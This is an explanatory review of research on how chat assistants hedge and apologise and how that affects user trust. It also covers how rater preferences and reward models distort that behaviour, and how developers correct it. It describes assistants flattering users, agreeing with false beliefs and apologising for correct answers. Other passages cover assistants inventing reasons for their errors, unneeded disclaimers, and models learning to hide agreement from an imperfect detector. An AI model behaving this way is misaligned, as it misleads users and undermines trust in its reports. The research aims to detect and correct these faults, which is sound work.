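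This creates a conflict for training on ratings, because raters tend to mark hedged answers down. In Marvin's game, a hedge on a wrong answer saves a point for a player who would otherwise have relied on that answer. A rater comparing two answers sees the hedge but usually doesn't act on either answer, so the rating doesn't reflect the error that the hedge could prevent. A rater who doesn't know that the plain answer is wrong may find it more helpful. A reward model trained on such choices will learn to score hedged answers lower without accounting for the errors they prevent.

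However, raters are sometimes right to dislike hedges, because a hedge on a correct answer loses Marvin's player a point and takes up a real user's time. Their dislike conflicts most with users' interests when the answer is wrong, which is when users most need a hedge.

The conflict may be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues note that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms or use a system repeatedly. The conflict may also depend on how the hedge is worded. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's wish to use the system, but their four-point gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. Neither kind of hedge, then, clearly improved decisions without making the system less appealing.

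## Does repeated apology reduce users' trust?

A hedge warns users before they rely on an answer, whereas an apology for an error comes afterwards. An assistant that has apologised five times in a conversation has usually also been wrong, or been accused of being wrong, five times. If the user trusts it less by the end, the cause could be the errors, the apologies or both.

Researchers have partial answers about whether a single apology restores any trust and whether some kinds of apology work better than others. They have very little evidence about whether the benefit fades with repetition, or whether repeated apologies leave users with less trust than if the assistant had made the same errors without apologising. Most of their experiments use robots. They use the term "trust repair" for anything a system says or does after an error to win back trust.

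### Does one apology help?

On average, one apology seems to help a little, though results vary between experiments. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, reviewed seven earlier experiments in which robots apologised. Apologies restored trust in three of them and had no detectable effect in another three. In the seventh, they lowered people's opinion of the robot's performance, though not of its honesty. The type of error doesn't explain these differences, because robots gave bad advice both in experiments where apologies restored trust and in experiments where they didn't.

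The same two researchers later pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, comparing each kind of repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). This suggests that words do little to undo the damage. But an apology takes only one short sentence, so even a small benefit could be worth having if it doesn't wear off and the apologies don't become irritating.

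There is less evidence from chat assistants. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a language-model chat assistant. People trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. Knowing that an instruction was wrong helps people correct the car, so this information may matter more than any apology that comes with it.

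Another experiment suggests that apologizing isn't especially effective at restoring trust. According to TU Dortmund, Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche showed 261 people conversational agents that made an error. Some agents then responded as a person might, with an apology or a follow-up question. Others gave a technical explanation of the output or offered counterfactual options. Both approaches restored people's self-reported trust to a similar degree.

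### Explanation, empathy or just "sorry"?

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology in a preregistered study of 162 people. A rote apology was a bare "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology added the cause of the error. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm the error could do.

Participants read conversations in which a fictional user noticed an error and objected. They then saw two apologies, each followed by the same correction, and chose the one they preferred. Each participant made nine choices, comparing every pair of the three apologies for each of three errors. The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry formula.

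| The chatbot's error | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Harm described in the empathic apology | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong time for a booking | It overlooked a time difference | Confusion and inconvenience | Explanatory first, then empathic, then rote |
| Suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes problem-solving | Stereotypes in its training data | Unfair limits on people's choices | Empathic first, with no reliable difference between the other two |
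| Cites a paper that doesn't exist | It writes from patterns without checking | Frustration, wasted time and doubts about honesty | No reliable preference |

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall. For the invented paper, no preference was statistically significant. The closest was for the explanatory apology over the rote one (p = 0.04), which missed the threshold of about 0.017 that the researchers had set for three comparisons.

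The wording helps explain these results. The explanation of the booking error is useful to Alice because she can state the time zone next time. The explanation of the biased career advice repeats the offensive assumption and then points to the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. After the invented citation, the chatbot explains that it doesn't verify what it writes and then offers another citation, which a careful reader would also doubt. Ashktorab and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear preference to users' uncertainty, and the chatbot's explanation may have added to that uncertainty.

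When participants picked an explanatory apology, 51% said they appreciated the explanation, and when they picked a rote one, 61% said they liked its brevity. Among those who rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% of excuses or shifted blame. Participants rarely mentioned trust, which came up in 4.5% of the reasons for choosing an explanatory apology and 2.6% of those for choosing an empathic one.

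The study measured which apology people preferred and didn't follow their trust over time. Participants said whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time, but only once for each error, so their answers can't show whether one apology restored more trust than another. People were more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented paper.

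Participants were also reading about someone else's problem, and Alice thanked the chatbot whichever apology they chose. Raters are in much the same position when they compare two answers for a preference dataset, so the study is better evidence of which apologies training on ratings would reward than of which ones restore trust. If raters share these tastes, training would favour apologies that explain the error, including those whose explanations participants in the bias case saw as excuses.

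Whom the apology blames may also matter. In an online study of 37 people, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found that agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* examined a similar question with 193 people who took investment advice from an AI agent over five rounds. According to a summary by Ashktorab and colleagues, human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming outside causes. A chat assistant is hard to place in either group because it writes like a person but has no face or body.

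### Three errors, three apologies

The best-known experiment on repeated errors and apologies is Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), in which 240 people worked with a robot in a simulated warehouse. The robot fetched boxes, and participants checked each serial number against a display. They gained a point for loading a correct box and lost one for loading a wrong box. The robot brought the wrong box three times. Depending on the group, it then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better.

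Participants answered nine questions about the robot's trustworthiness, which the researchers divide into ability (skill at the job), integrity (honesty and adherence to principles) and benevolence (acting unselfishly). After three errors, none of the four strategies had fully restored ratings of overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored ratings of benevolence about equally well, and denials did worst throughout. This makes sense because an apology may suggest that the robot means well, but it isn't evidence that the robot will pick the right box next time.

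In a World Economic Forum account (2023), Robert said the results supported the adage "three strikes and you're out". Esterwood warned that a robot should master a new task before trying to repair trust, or it might lose that trust for good. The experiment can't support conclusions that strong. Participants rated trustworthiness only once, as Esterwood (2023) acknowledges in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, so nobody can tell whether the first apology worked better than the third. The task also involved only ten boxes, too few to show whether trust would return after a long run without errors.

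The experiment in *Having the Right Attitude* comes closer to measuring the effect of repetition. It used the same warehouse, with five groups of 20 people. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each error, it told one group "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time". It gave a denial to the second group, an explanation to the third and a promise to the fourth, and said nothing to the fifth. Participants rated their trust shortly before and after each error.

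The researchers also compared the silent robot with one that made no errors. The second column below shows how much more trust people lost with the silent robot, in points on the trust scale. The third shows how much of the variation in lost trust was associated with what the robot said, after accounting for people's general tendency to trust and their attitude toward robots.

| Error | Extra trust lost with the silent robot | Variation associated with the robot's response | p-value for the response |
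|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08 | 9% | 0.063 |
| Second | 0.93 | 5% | 0.30 |
| Third | 1.00 | 2% | 0.77 |

Errors reduced trust even when the robot never apologised. What the robot said made no statistically significant difference to trust overall after any of the three errors. The shrinking percentages suggest the effect may fade, and an analysis of all three errors together found that the differences between groups changed from one error to the next (p = 0.01). But that analysis covered all five groups, so it doesn't show that apologies in particular lost their effect.

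After the second error, promises worked better on people who liked the idea of working with robots. The effects of the other strategies did not depend significantly on this attitude. Esterwood later summarised the experiment as showing that repairs affected trust only after the second error, a broader claim than this result.

The experiment found no significant difference between apology and silence, but this is weak evidence that apologies do nothing. With 20 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. It could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in trust.

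Esterwood and Robert also measured lost trust only as the drop around each error, counting any rise as zero. Someone who loses a point at each of three errors but regains it before the next error ends one point down, while someone who regains nothing ends three points down, yet both have the same three drops. If repeated apologies slowly wore away people's patience between errors, this analysis would miss it.

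### Did the errors or the apologies do it?

To tell whether repeated apologies reduce trust, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same errors without apologies. Suppose users' trust falls from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale over three errors, each followed by an apology. The errors may have lowered trust by two points while the apologies had no effect, the errors may have lowered it by three points and the apologies restored one, or the errors and the apologies may each have lowered it by one. If trust in the comparison group falls from 6 to 3, the apologies restored one point.

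Trust should fall after errors. Suppose a participant expects the robot to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get nine boxes out of ten right. If they then watch it get seven right and three wrong, the combined record is 16 right out of 20, so they should now expect 80%. An apology gives them no reason to expect more, unless it comes with a sign that the robot has changed. Participants would have been mistaken to regain full trust after three errors in ten.

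An apology can also reduce trust by revealing an error. Everyone in the warehouse could see that the serial number was wrong, but a chat user may not know that a date or a dosage is wrong until the assistant admits it. The apology then lowers trust, but the user is better off for knowing. Researchers who measured only trust would count this as harm.

Repeating an apology is different from repeating an error, though the two usually happen together. *In praise of forgiveness* (2008) studied people who had wronged each other online and found that an apology restored the victim's trust only if the offender cooperated afterwards. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) list twelve components of an apology, including "reform", the stated resolve not to repeat the offence, and "demonstration", which is following through. An assistant that apologises for miscounting a list and then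 miscounts it again has not followed through. Its second apology would probably carry less weight even if users didn't mind hearing "sorry" twice.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate the two, researchers would give all participants the same errors at the same points, followed by the same corrections, and randomly vary which errors came with an apology. Three errors allow eight patterns, from no apologies to an apology for every error. This table uses four of them, with invented trust ratings, to show how the comparison works.

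| Apology after error 1 | Apology after error 2 | Apology after error 3 | Final trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 4.0 |
| No | No | Yes | 4.4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.3 |

In this example, apologising for the third error raises trust by 0.4 points if it is the first apology the user has heard, but lowers it by 0.2 if it is the third. Every group has seen three errors, so the earlier apologies must explain the difference. Users who hear three apologies still trust the assistant 0.3 points more than those who hear none. A further apology can therefore help less, or even reduce trust, while apologising every time still leaves trust higher than never apologising. A study would need to report both comparisons, because neither can be calculated from the other.

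Silence makes sense for a robot, but a chat assistant has to reply when a user objects, so the "no apology" version should give the corrected answer and acknowledge the error in neutral words, such as "That date was wrong". Comparing it with "I'm sorry, that date was wrong" would separate the effect of the apology from the effect of admitting the error. The researchers should also record whether people check the next answer, as Zhou and colleagues did in the Marvin game, because people's trust ratings may not match their behavior.

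Such an experiment would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 for the four groups in the table, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. Detecting a decline of that size in an apology's benefit would take twice as many people.

None of the experiments above varies the number of apologies in this way. *Having the Right Attitude* comes closest, since it compares three apologies with none after identical errors, but it has no groups with one or two. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* also includes a silent robot, but it compares kinds of repair, and found compensation the most effective. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) outline a newer study in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*. It will test whether a joke helps a robot's apology after a minor error and hurts it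 after a serious one, but each participant will encounter only one error. It therefore remains unknown whether repeated apologies leave people with less trust than the same errors without apologies.

### From warehouse robots to chat assistants

The finding that errors reduce trust and that words restore only a little of it probably applies to chat assistants too. Their lack of a body may matter less than it seems to, because the warehouse robot was an animation on the participant's screen and its apologies appeared as text as well as speech. Denials did worst in the warehouse study, and in a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's denials caused more discomfort than its apologies. Users are unlikely to be more tolerant of a chat assistant that denies an obvious error, though an assistant that is right should still stand by its answer.

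Other differences mean the results about repetition may not apply to chat assistants. The robot used the same sentence every time, while an assistant can vary its wording, explain each error or add sympathy. Users might find varied apologies more sincere, or they might simply find them longer. An assistant's errors also vary, and someone who has seen it invent a source may still trust it to edit a letter. The warehouse participants had one robot and one task, whereas a chat user can switch to a rival product.

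How human the system seems could also matter. In an earlier experiment that Esterwood summarises, people thought a robot that apologised had less integrity when it looked human-like than when it looked machine-like. Fluent first-person apologies might have a similar effect in a chat assistant, but this is a guess, because the experiment compared robots' appearance.

The largest difference is that the robot apologised only when it was wrong, whereas Alnasser and colleagues found that chat assistants often apologise when they are right. The robot experiments included no needless apologies, so they can't show how a run of them affects trust.

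### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that a chatbot can produce only a rote apology, however elaborate its wording. They compare it to the recorded message that a bank plays to callers on hold. They take their standard for a serious apology from the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a "categorical apology". These include accepting responsibility, naming the moral principle involved, feeling sorrow and committing to reform. Few human apologies have all twelve, so lacking some of them doesn't prove that a chatbot's apology isn't genuine, and Magnus and colleagues offer two further arguments that it isn't.

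Apologising is something a person does by speaking, like an umpire calling a play, and it takes a speaker with the right standing and attitudes. The speaker has to believe "I did this" and regret it. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that chatbots might have beliefs about the world, but find it implausible that chatbots have the beliefs about themselves that an apology needs.

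The other argument is moral. Accepting an apology presupposes that the other party is accountable and can credibly commit to change, but many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. Even if a chatbot later does better, it isn't because it decided to when it apologised. Chatbots also apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless. In one of the paper's examples, a user opens a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming to have lost $130 because of an earlier answer. Before asking what the answer was about, Copilot says it is "really sorry" and wants to make things right.

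One possible defence of chatbot apologies is that users can treat them as a useful pretence, much as people use Orion's belt to find a star without believing in a hunter in the sky. Magnus and colleagues accept this defence for factual statements, because pretending that a chatbot has asserted something gives the user a claim about the world to check. But they argue that pretending the chatbot is sorry only leads the user to imagine things about the chatbot.

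This seems right for a bare "I'm sorry" but too strong for an apology that explains the error. "I didn't account for the time zone" gives a cause that the user can check and avoid next time. But the explanation has to be true to be useful, and assistants can invent reasons for their errors, as ChatGPT did when it apologized to Janelle Shane about radishes.

The point about memory is also weaker than the rest of the moral argument. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that some chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, and one that remembers a correction can at least avoid repeating the error with the same user. But remembering a correction is not the same as committing to reform. A developer can make that commitment and retrain the model, so perhaps the chatbot apologises on the company's behalf, as a shop assistant does for a late delivery. Many users already see responsibility this way.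 When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots control and answer for their actions, about 31% of the written explanations pointed to the people behind them. But usually nobody at the company has looked at the error when the chatbot says "I'm sorry", so the apology doesn't reflect a decision to reform.

Researchers can study how these apologies affect users whether or not anyone means them. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz would presumably agree, since all three worked with Ashktorab on *Who's Sorry Now*, which says it is enough that the words would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. The study also found that people who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to prefer empathic apologies. One would expect the opposite if sympathy worked only on people who believe there is a mind behind it. The effect was small, and the researchers tested many personal traits, so the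 finding needs to be replicated.

The philosophical argument affects how to interpret such studies. If an apology implies a reform that won't happen, the trust it restores is misplaced, and if researchers count higher trust as success, the most misleading apology will score best. Magnus and colleagues suggest that future chatbots might apologise more strongly for more serious errors, signal credibly that they will avoid similar ones, and decline to apologise when they were right. Users could then learn something from an apology without believing that anyone was sorry.

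How much users learn from an apology depends on how often the assistant apologises for correct answers. Suppose an assistant is right in 90% of the cases where a user objects, and apologises for 80% of its errors. If it also apologises for 30% of its correct answers, an answer it apologises for has only a 23% chance of being wrong. If it apologises for just 2% of its correct answers, that chance rises to 82%. In the first case, a user who takes each apology as an admission of error will usually be doubting a correct answer.

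## How do developers correct too much or too little hedging and apology?

Developers can change how an assistant hedges and apologises by editing the ratings, the reward model, the training objective, or the written standards behind all three. Most published tests evaluate only the reward model, so they show what training would encourage but not how the finished assistant would talk.

### Changing the ratings

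The simplest correction is to change the instructions given to raters. OpenAI asked its raters to favor epistemic humility, and Anthropic asked its raters to favor less evasive answers. Neither reported how the same raters would have judged the same answers under other instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Changing who rates the answers may also help. Shapira and colleagues point out that someone who rates answers to their own prompt shares any misconception in it, so an answer that agrees will look correct to them. They conjecture that independent raters would make reward models less sycophantic, but they don't test this. Independent raters might still favour the more supportive reply, even when they know the user is wrong.

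Developers can also edit existing ratings. Movva and colleagues did this with Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals, many of which favoured unsafe answers. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where one answer most clearly refused and the other didn't. They then trained a reward model on the edited votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard set of questions for reward models.

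The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other questions, including maths and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error. Guessing would have scored 25% on safety, so training on the original votes had led the model to score unsafe answers higher. Even after the change, it got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

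The same edit changed the site's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, enough to win about 66% of votes against a model it had previously tied with. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A developer who uses Arena scores to choose between versions of an assistant may therefore be selecting against appropriate refusals.

Relabelling overrules the raters, which is easy to justify when they voted for dangerous content. It is harder to justify for hedges, because raters were right to prefer a plain, correct answer to a hedged one. The votes that need changing are those for plain answers that were wrong, and finding them requires checking the facts. Movva and colleagues describe the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF as a risk because a model could learn to avoid expressing any doubt, when the raters may only have wanted a helpful answer. They suggest generating answers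 that guard against models learning such unintended preferences. For hedges, these could include pairs in which the confident answer is wrong and the tentative one is right.

Some disagreements between raters can be settled differently for different users. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater a separate weight for this feature slightly improved predictions of their other choices. Developers could adjust the warmth of apologies to each user in the same way. Hedges about facts are different, because a user who dislikes them still needs to know which answers are doubtful.

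### Removing the hedge penalty from a reward model

Fein and colleagues, whose minimal pairs showed that reward models penalise hedges even on wrong answers, also tried to remove the penalty without retraining. A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, and then converts that list into a score. The researchers collected these lists for answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without the hedge. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, **v**, that marks hedging. They then removed that direction from every list:

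**h**_new = **h** − α(**v**·**h**)**v**

The product **v**·**h** measures how far the list points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. For hedges, α was 1, which removes the whole component.

In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**, so the score changes in proportion to α. Suppose a hedge lowers the score by two points through this direction. Setting α to 0.5 would cut the penalty to one point, and setting it to 1 would remove it. Setting it to 1.5 would make the hedge raise the score by one point, an unintended reward for hedging.

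With α = 1 and a score of this kind, hedges have no average effect on the score across the pairs used to find **v**, because **v** is the average difference between the hedged and plain answers in those pairs. The hedged answer will still score higher in some pairs and the plain answer in others. In all five reward models, the plain answer continued to score higher on questions the model could already answer correctly, but the hedged answer now scored higher on those it got wrong. The models' internal numbers evidently carried some information about their own uncertainty, which the general penalty on hedges had hidden.

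The correction seems to do little harm to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after it, though the formal test only ruled out a loss of five points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard. The correction also worked on more varied answers. When the original and corrected models chose different answers, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected model's choice expressed more uncertainty.

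Fein and colleagues also tried the method on the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high". The table shows how closely each reward model's preferred label corresponded to the answer's correctness, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
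| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The right strength, α, depends on the model. Full removal doubled the match for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, whose preferences for confident labels already contained useful information. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose α, and the best value might differ for other kinds of question.

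The method didn't work for sycophancy. AllenAI's model favoured the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when the suggestion was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. When a user is right, agreeing is also the correct answer, so the reward model's signals for agreement and accuracy overlap. Hedging is easier to separate from accuracy because a hedge can be added to any answer without changing what it claims.

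### Rewarding confidence only when the answer is right

To teach a model when to sound confident, developers have to make the reward depend on whether the answer is correct, which removing a bias doesn't do. Suppose the assistant states its confidence as a number *c* between 0 and 1. An obvious rule, adding *c* to the reward if the answer is right and subtracting it if the answer is wrong, would train overconfidence. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, this rule adds *c*(2*p* − 1) to its reward on average, so it does best by claiming complete certainty whenever *p* is above one half.

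The Brier score, a standard measure for judging weather forecasts, avoids the problem by penalising the squared error:

average reward = −*p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

The average reward is highest when the assistant's stated confidence, *c*, equals its chance of being right, *p*, because the slope of this formula with respect to *c* is 2(*p* − *c*). An assistant with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.30 points on average if it claims certainty, 0.25 if it claims 50% and 0.21 if it claims 70%.

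The developer still has to reward correct answers separately, because an assistant that gave a wrong answer and claimed 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score. The method also needs training questions with known answers, so it suits exam questions better than advice about a neighbour who might sue. Most users read words rather than numbers, and turning "probably" into a value for *c* requires knowing how people interpret it. The players in the Marvin game disagreed about several common phrases.

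### A penalty for agreement, and one for apology

Shapira and colleagues propose changing what training maximises, so that it can't make a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

r_corrected = r − d·g

where *d* is the size of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the weight that training gives each agreeing answer by a factor of e^(−βd). If m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the rest, the share of agreement stays the same when m₁·e^(−βd) = m₀. The penalty is therefore

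d = ln(m₁/m₀)/β

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀, since training wouldn't increase agreement in that case.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, this penalty produces the one closest to the model ordinary RLHF would give. The penalty doesn't affect which of two agreeing answers is more likely, or which of two disagreeing answers is, so it preserves whatever else raters taught the model within each group.

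The penalty needs a detector for *g*, which could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal numbers. A detector can miss implicit agreement, such as an answer that presents only the facts that suit the user, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways that go undetected. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their own minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

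The starting model may also be a poor standard. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, base models gave up correct answers more often than fully trained ones, so a model could cave often and still do no worse than its base model.

Nobody in this work derives a penalty for apologies, but the same formula would apply. If raters prefer apologetic answers 55% of the time and those answers otherwise have the same spread of rewards as the rest, a penalty of 0.20 points exactly cancels the bonus. The penalty works less well when apologies differ in quality. In the earlier example, 5% of apologies came with the correction of a serious mistake and scored 2, while the rest were padding and scored −0.5. At β = 3, keeping apologies at their original 10% of answers would take a penalty of about one point on every apology. Nearly all the remaining apologies would be useful, but useful apologies would have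 made up more than two-thirds of all answers without the penalty, so it would suppress most of the corrections that raters valued.

A better version would apply only when the assistant has nothing to apologise for, just as the agreement penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. The developer would need to know whether the assistant's previous answer was correct, and the detector would have to tell apology from sympathy. It should also catch substitutes such as "You're absolutely right", or training could remove the word "sorry" and leave the false admission of error.

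### What the developers' written standards say

A written standard affects an assistant only when developers use it, for instance to write example answers, instruct raters or set reward rules. OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used the same order, without "no answer", to test reward models.

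The ranking doesn't say how doubtful an answer must be before the assistant should hedge, because that depends on the gaps between the outcomes. Suppose they are worth these points:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 4 |
| Hedged right answer | 3 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −5 |

Under these points, the assistant should hedge when it is less than 75% sure, as in the earlier reward example, but give no answer when it is less than 40% sure. If a confident error about a drug dosage loses 21 points, the assistant should hedge any answer it is less than 95% sure of. Similarly, the Spec advises expressing uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high and, as a rule of thumb, mentioning doubt whenever that would or should change what the user does.

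The Spec's suggested wording is less convincing. It recommends "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Players in the Marvin game often relied on answers with the first two phrases, so an assistant that followed this advice would fail to warn many people. The Spec also says to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them.

Its examples count both too much and too little caution as faults.

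| Kind of phrase | Example marked as a violation | Example marked as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Saying only that it's "hard to say" why one company wants to buy another | Giving the reported reasons and noting that neither company has confirmed them |
| Disclaimer | Saying it isn't a licensed adviser, then listing general factors to consider | Declining to give direct financial advice, then offering general guidance and research |
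| Apology that opens a disagreement | "I apologize, but I cannot agree" that the Earth is flat | Stating the scientific consensus and asking why the user brought it up |
| Soothing language | Telling a suicidal user to look on the bright side | Expressing sympathy and giving crisis numbers |

Whether a response includes an apology doesn't seem to determine whether it complies with the Spec. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is compliant when the model has to keep an instruction confidential, but it is a violation when the model could have answered. Under the Spec, an assistant that makes a significant error should acknowledge it immediately and then correct it or ask for guidance, which it could do without saying sorry.

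OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The revision removes most of the detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. But they shouldn't adopt a perspective just because they think the user wants to hear it.

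This division is sensible because a user can reasonably choose a warmer or brisker manner but can't choose whether an answer is doubtful. The remaining risk is that a developer who learns people's preferred style from their approval is using the kind of signal that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. The new text does warn against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", according to Mowshowitz (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, where Mowshowitz compares the two versions, finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

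Anthropic's equivalent of the Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A rule such as "include a concise disclaimer" is easy to check, but a model can follow it where it serves no purpose. An honest character might guide a model in situations that no rule covers, but it is harder to test. Claude's system prompt contains more specific instructions on disclaimers and apologies. These can make the phrases shorter or rarer, but they don't identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

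OpenAI has also measured how well its models comply with the Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The company says some improvement over older models is expected because the Spec changed after it trained those older models. The overall score combines honesty with safety, obedience to instructions and work quality, so it could rise even if a model's hedging got worse. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI accepts its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

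### When a correction overshoots

Reward models used to favour long answers, so developers curated the training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that this correction went too far in several newer models, which would explain why those models gave lower scores to padded maths solutions.

Removing the length direction from the models' internal numbers reduced both this penalty and the older DeBERTa model's preference for length. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that had come to penalise length, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

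Corrections overshoot partly because a trait can be truly related to quality. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and if they do, a reward model whose scores are unrelated to length in the raw data must be penalising length. With hedges, a correction can instead add an unearned bonus. In the exam answers collected by Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than those with strengtheners, so a rater who cared only about correctness would choose the hedged answer just under 40% of the time. If a developer relabelled such pairs until hedged and strengthened answers each won half the time, hedges would gain a bonus of about 0.4 points. At β = 10, that could raise the share of hedged answers from 10% to more than 85%.

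Averages can also hide errors in both directions. Fein and colleagues note that methods that remove a length bias across a whole dataset may not remove it among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones training compares. A correction for hedging could likewise look balanced overall while encouraging needless hedges on easy questions and penalizing useful ones on hard ones.

### Matching the phrasing to the errors

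A lower hedge count is a poor target because a developer can reach it by removing hedges that were warranted. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and hedges 200 of its answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The table shows how three possible corrections score with the points used above.

| Version | Hedges on right answers | Hedges on wrong answers | Total points |
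|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 60 | 3,140 |
| Half the hedges removed at random | 70 | 30 | 3,120 |
| Hedges removed only from right answers | 40 | 60 | 3,240 |
| All hedges removed | 0 | 0 | 3,100 |

Someone who only counted hedges would see no difference between the two middle versions and would rank the last one first, although it has the lowest score. A model trained to hedge less might also switch to vague claims that are hard to prove wrong, which wouldn't appear in the count.

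The right amount of hedging also changes as assistants improve. A new version that makes half as many errors should hedge less, and a fixed quota would force it to express unwarranted doubt. Developers can avoid this by tracking how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, separately for easy and hard questions. For apologies, they can measure how often the assistant apologises after a real error and how often it does so after a correct answer. A good correction would reduce apologies after correct answers without making the assistant less likely to admit real mistakes.
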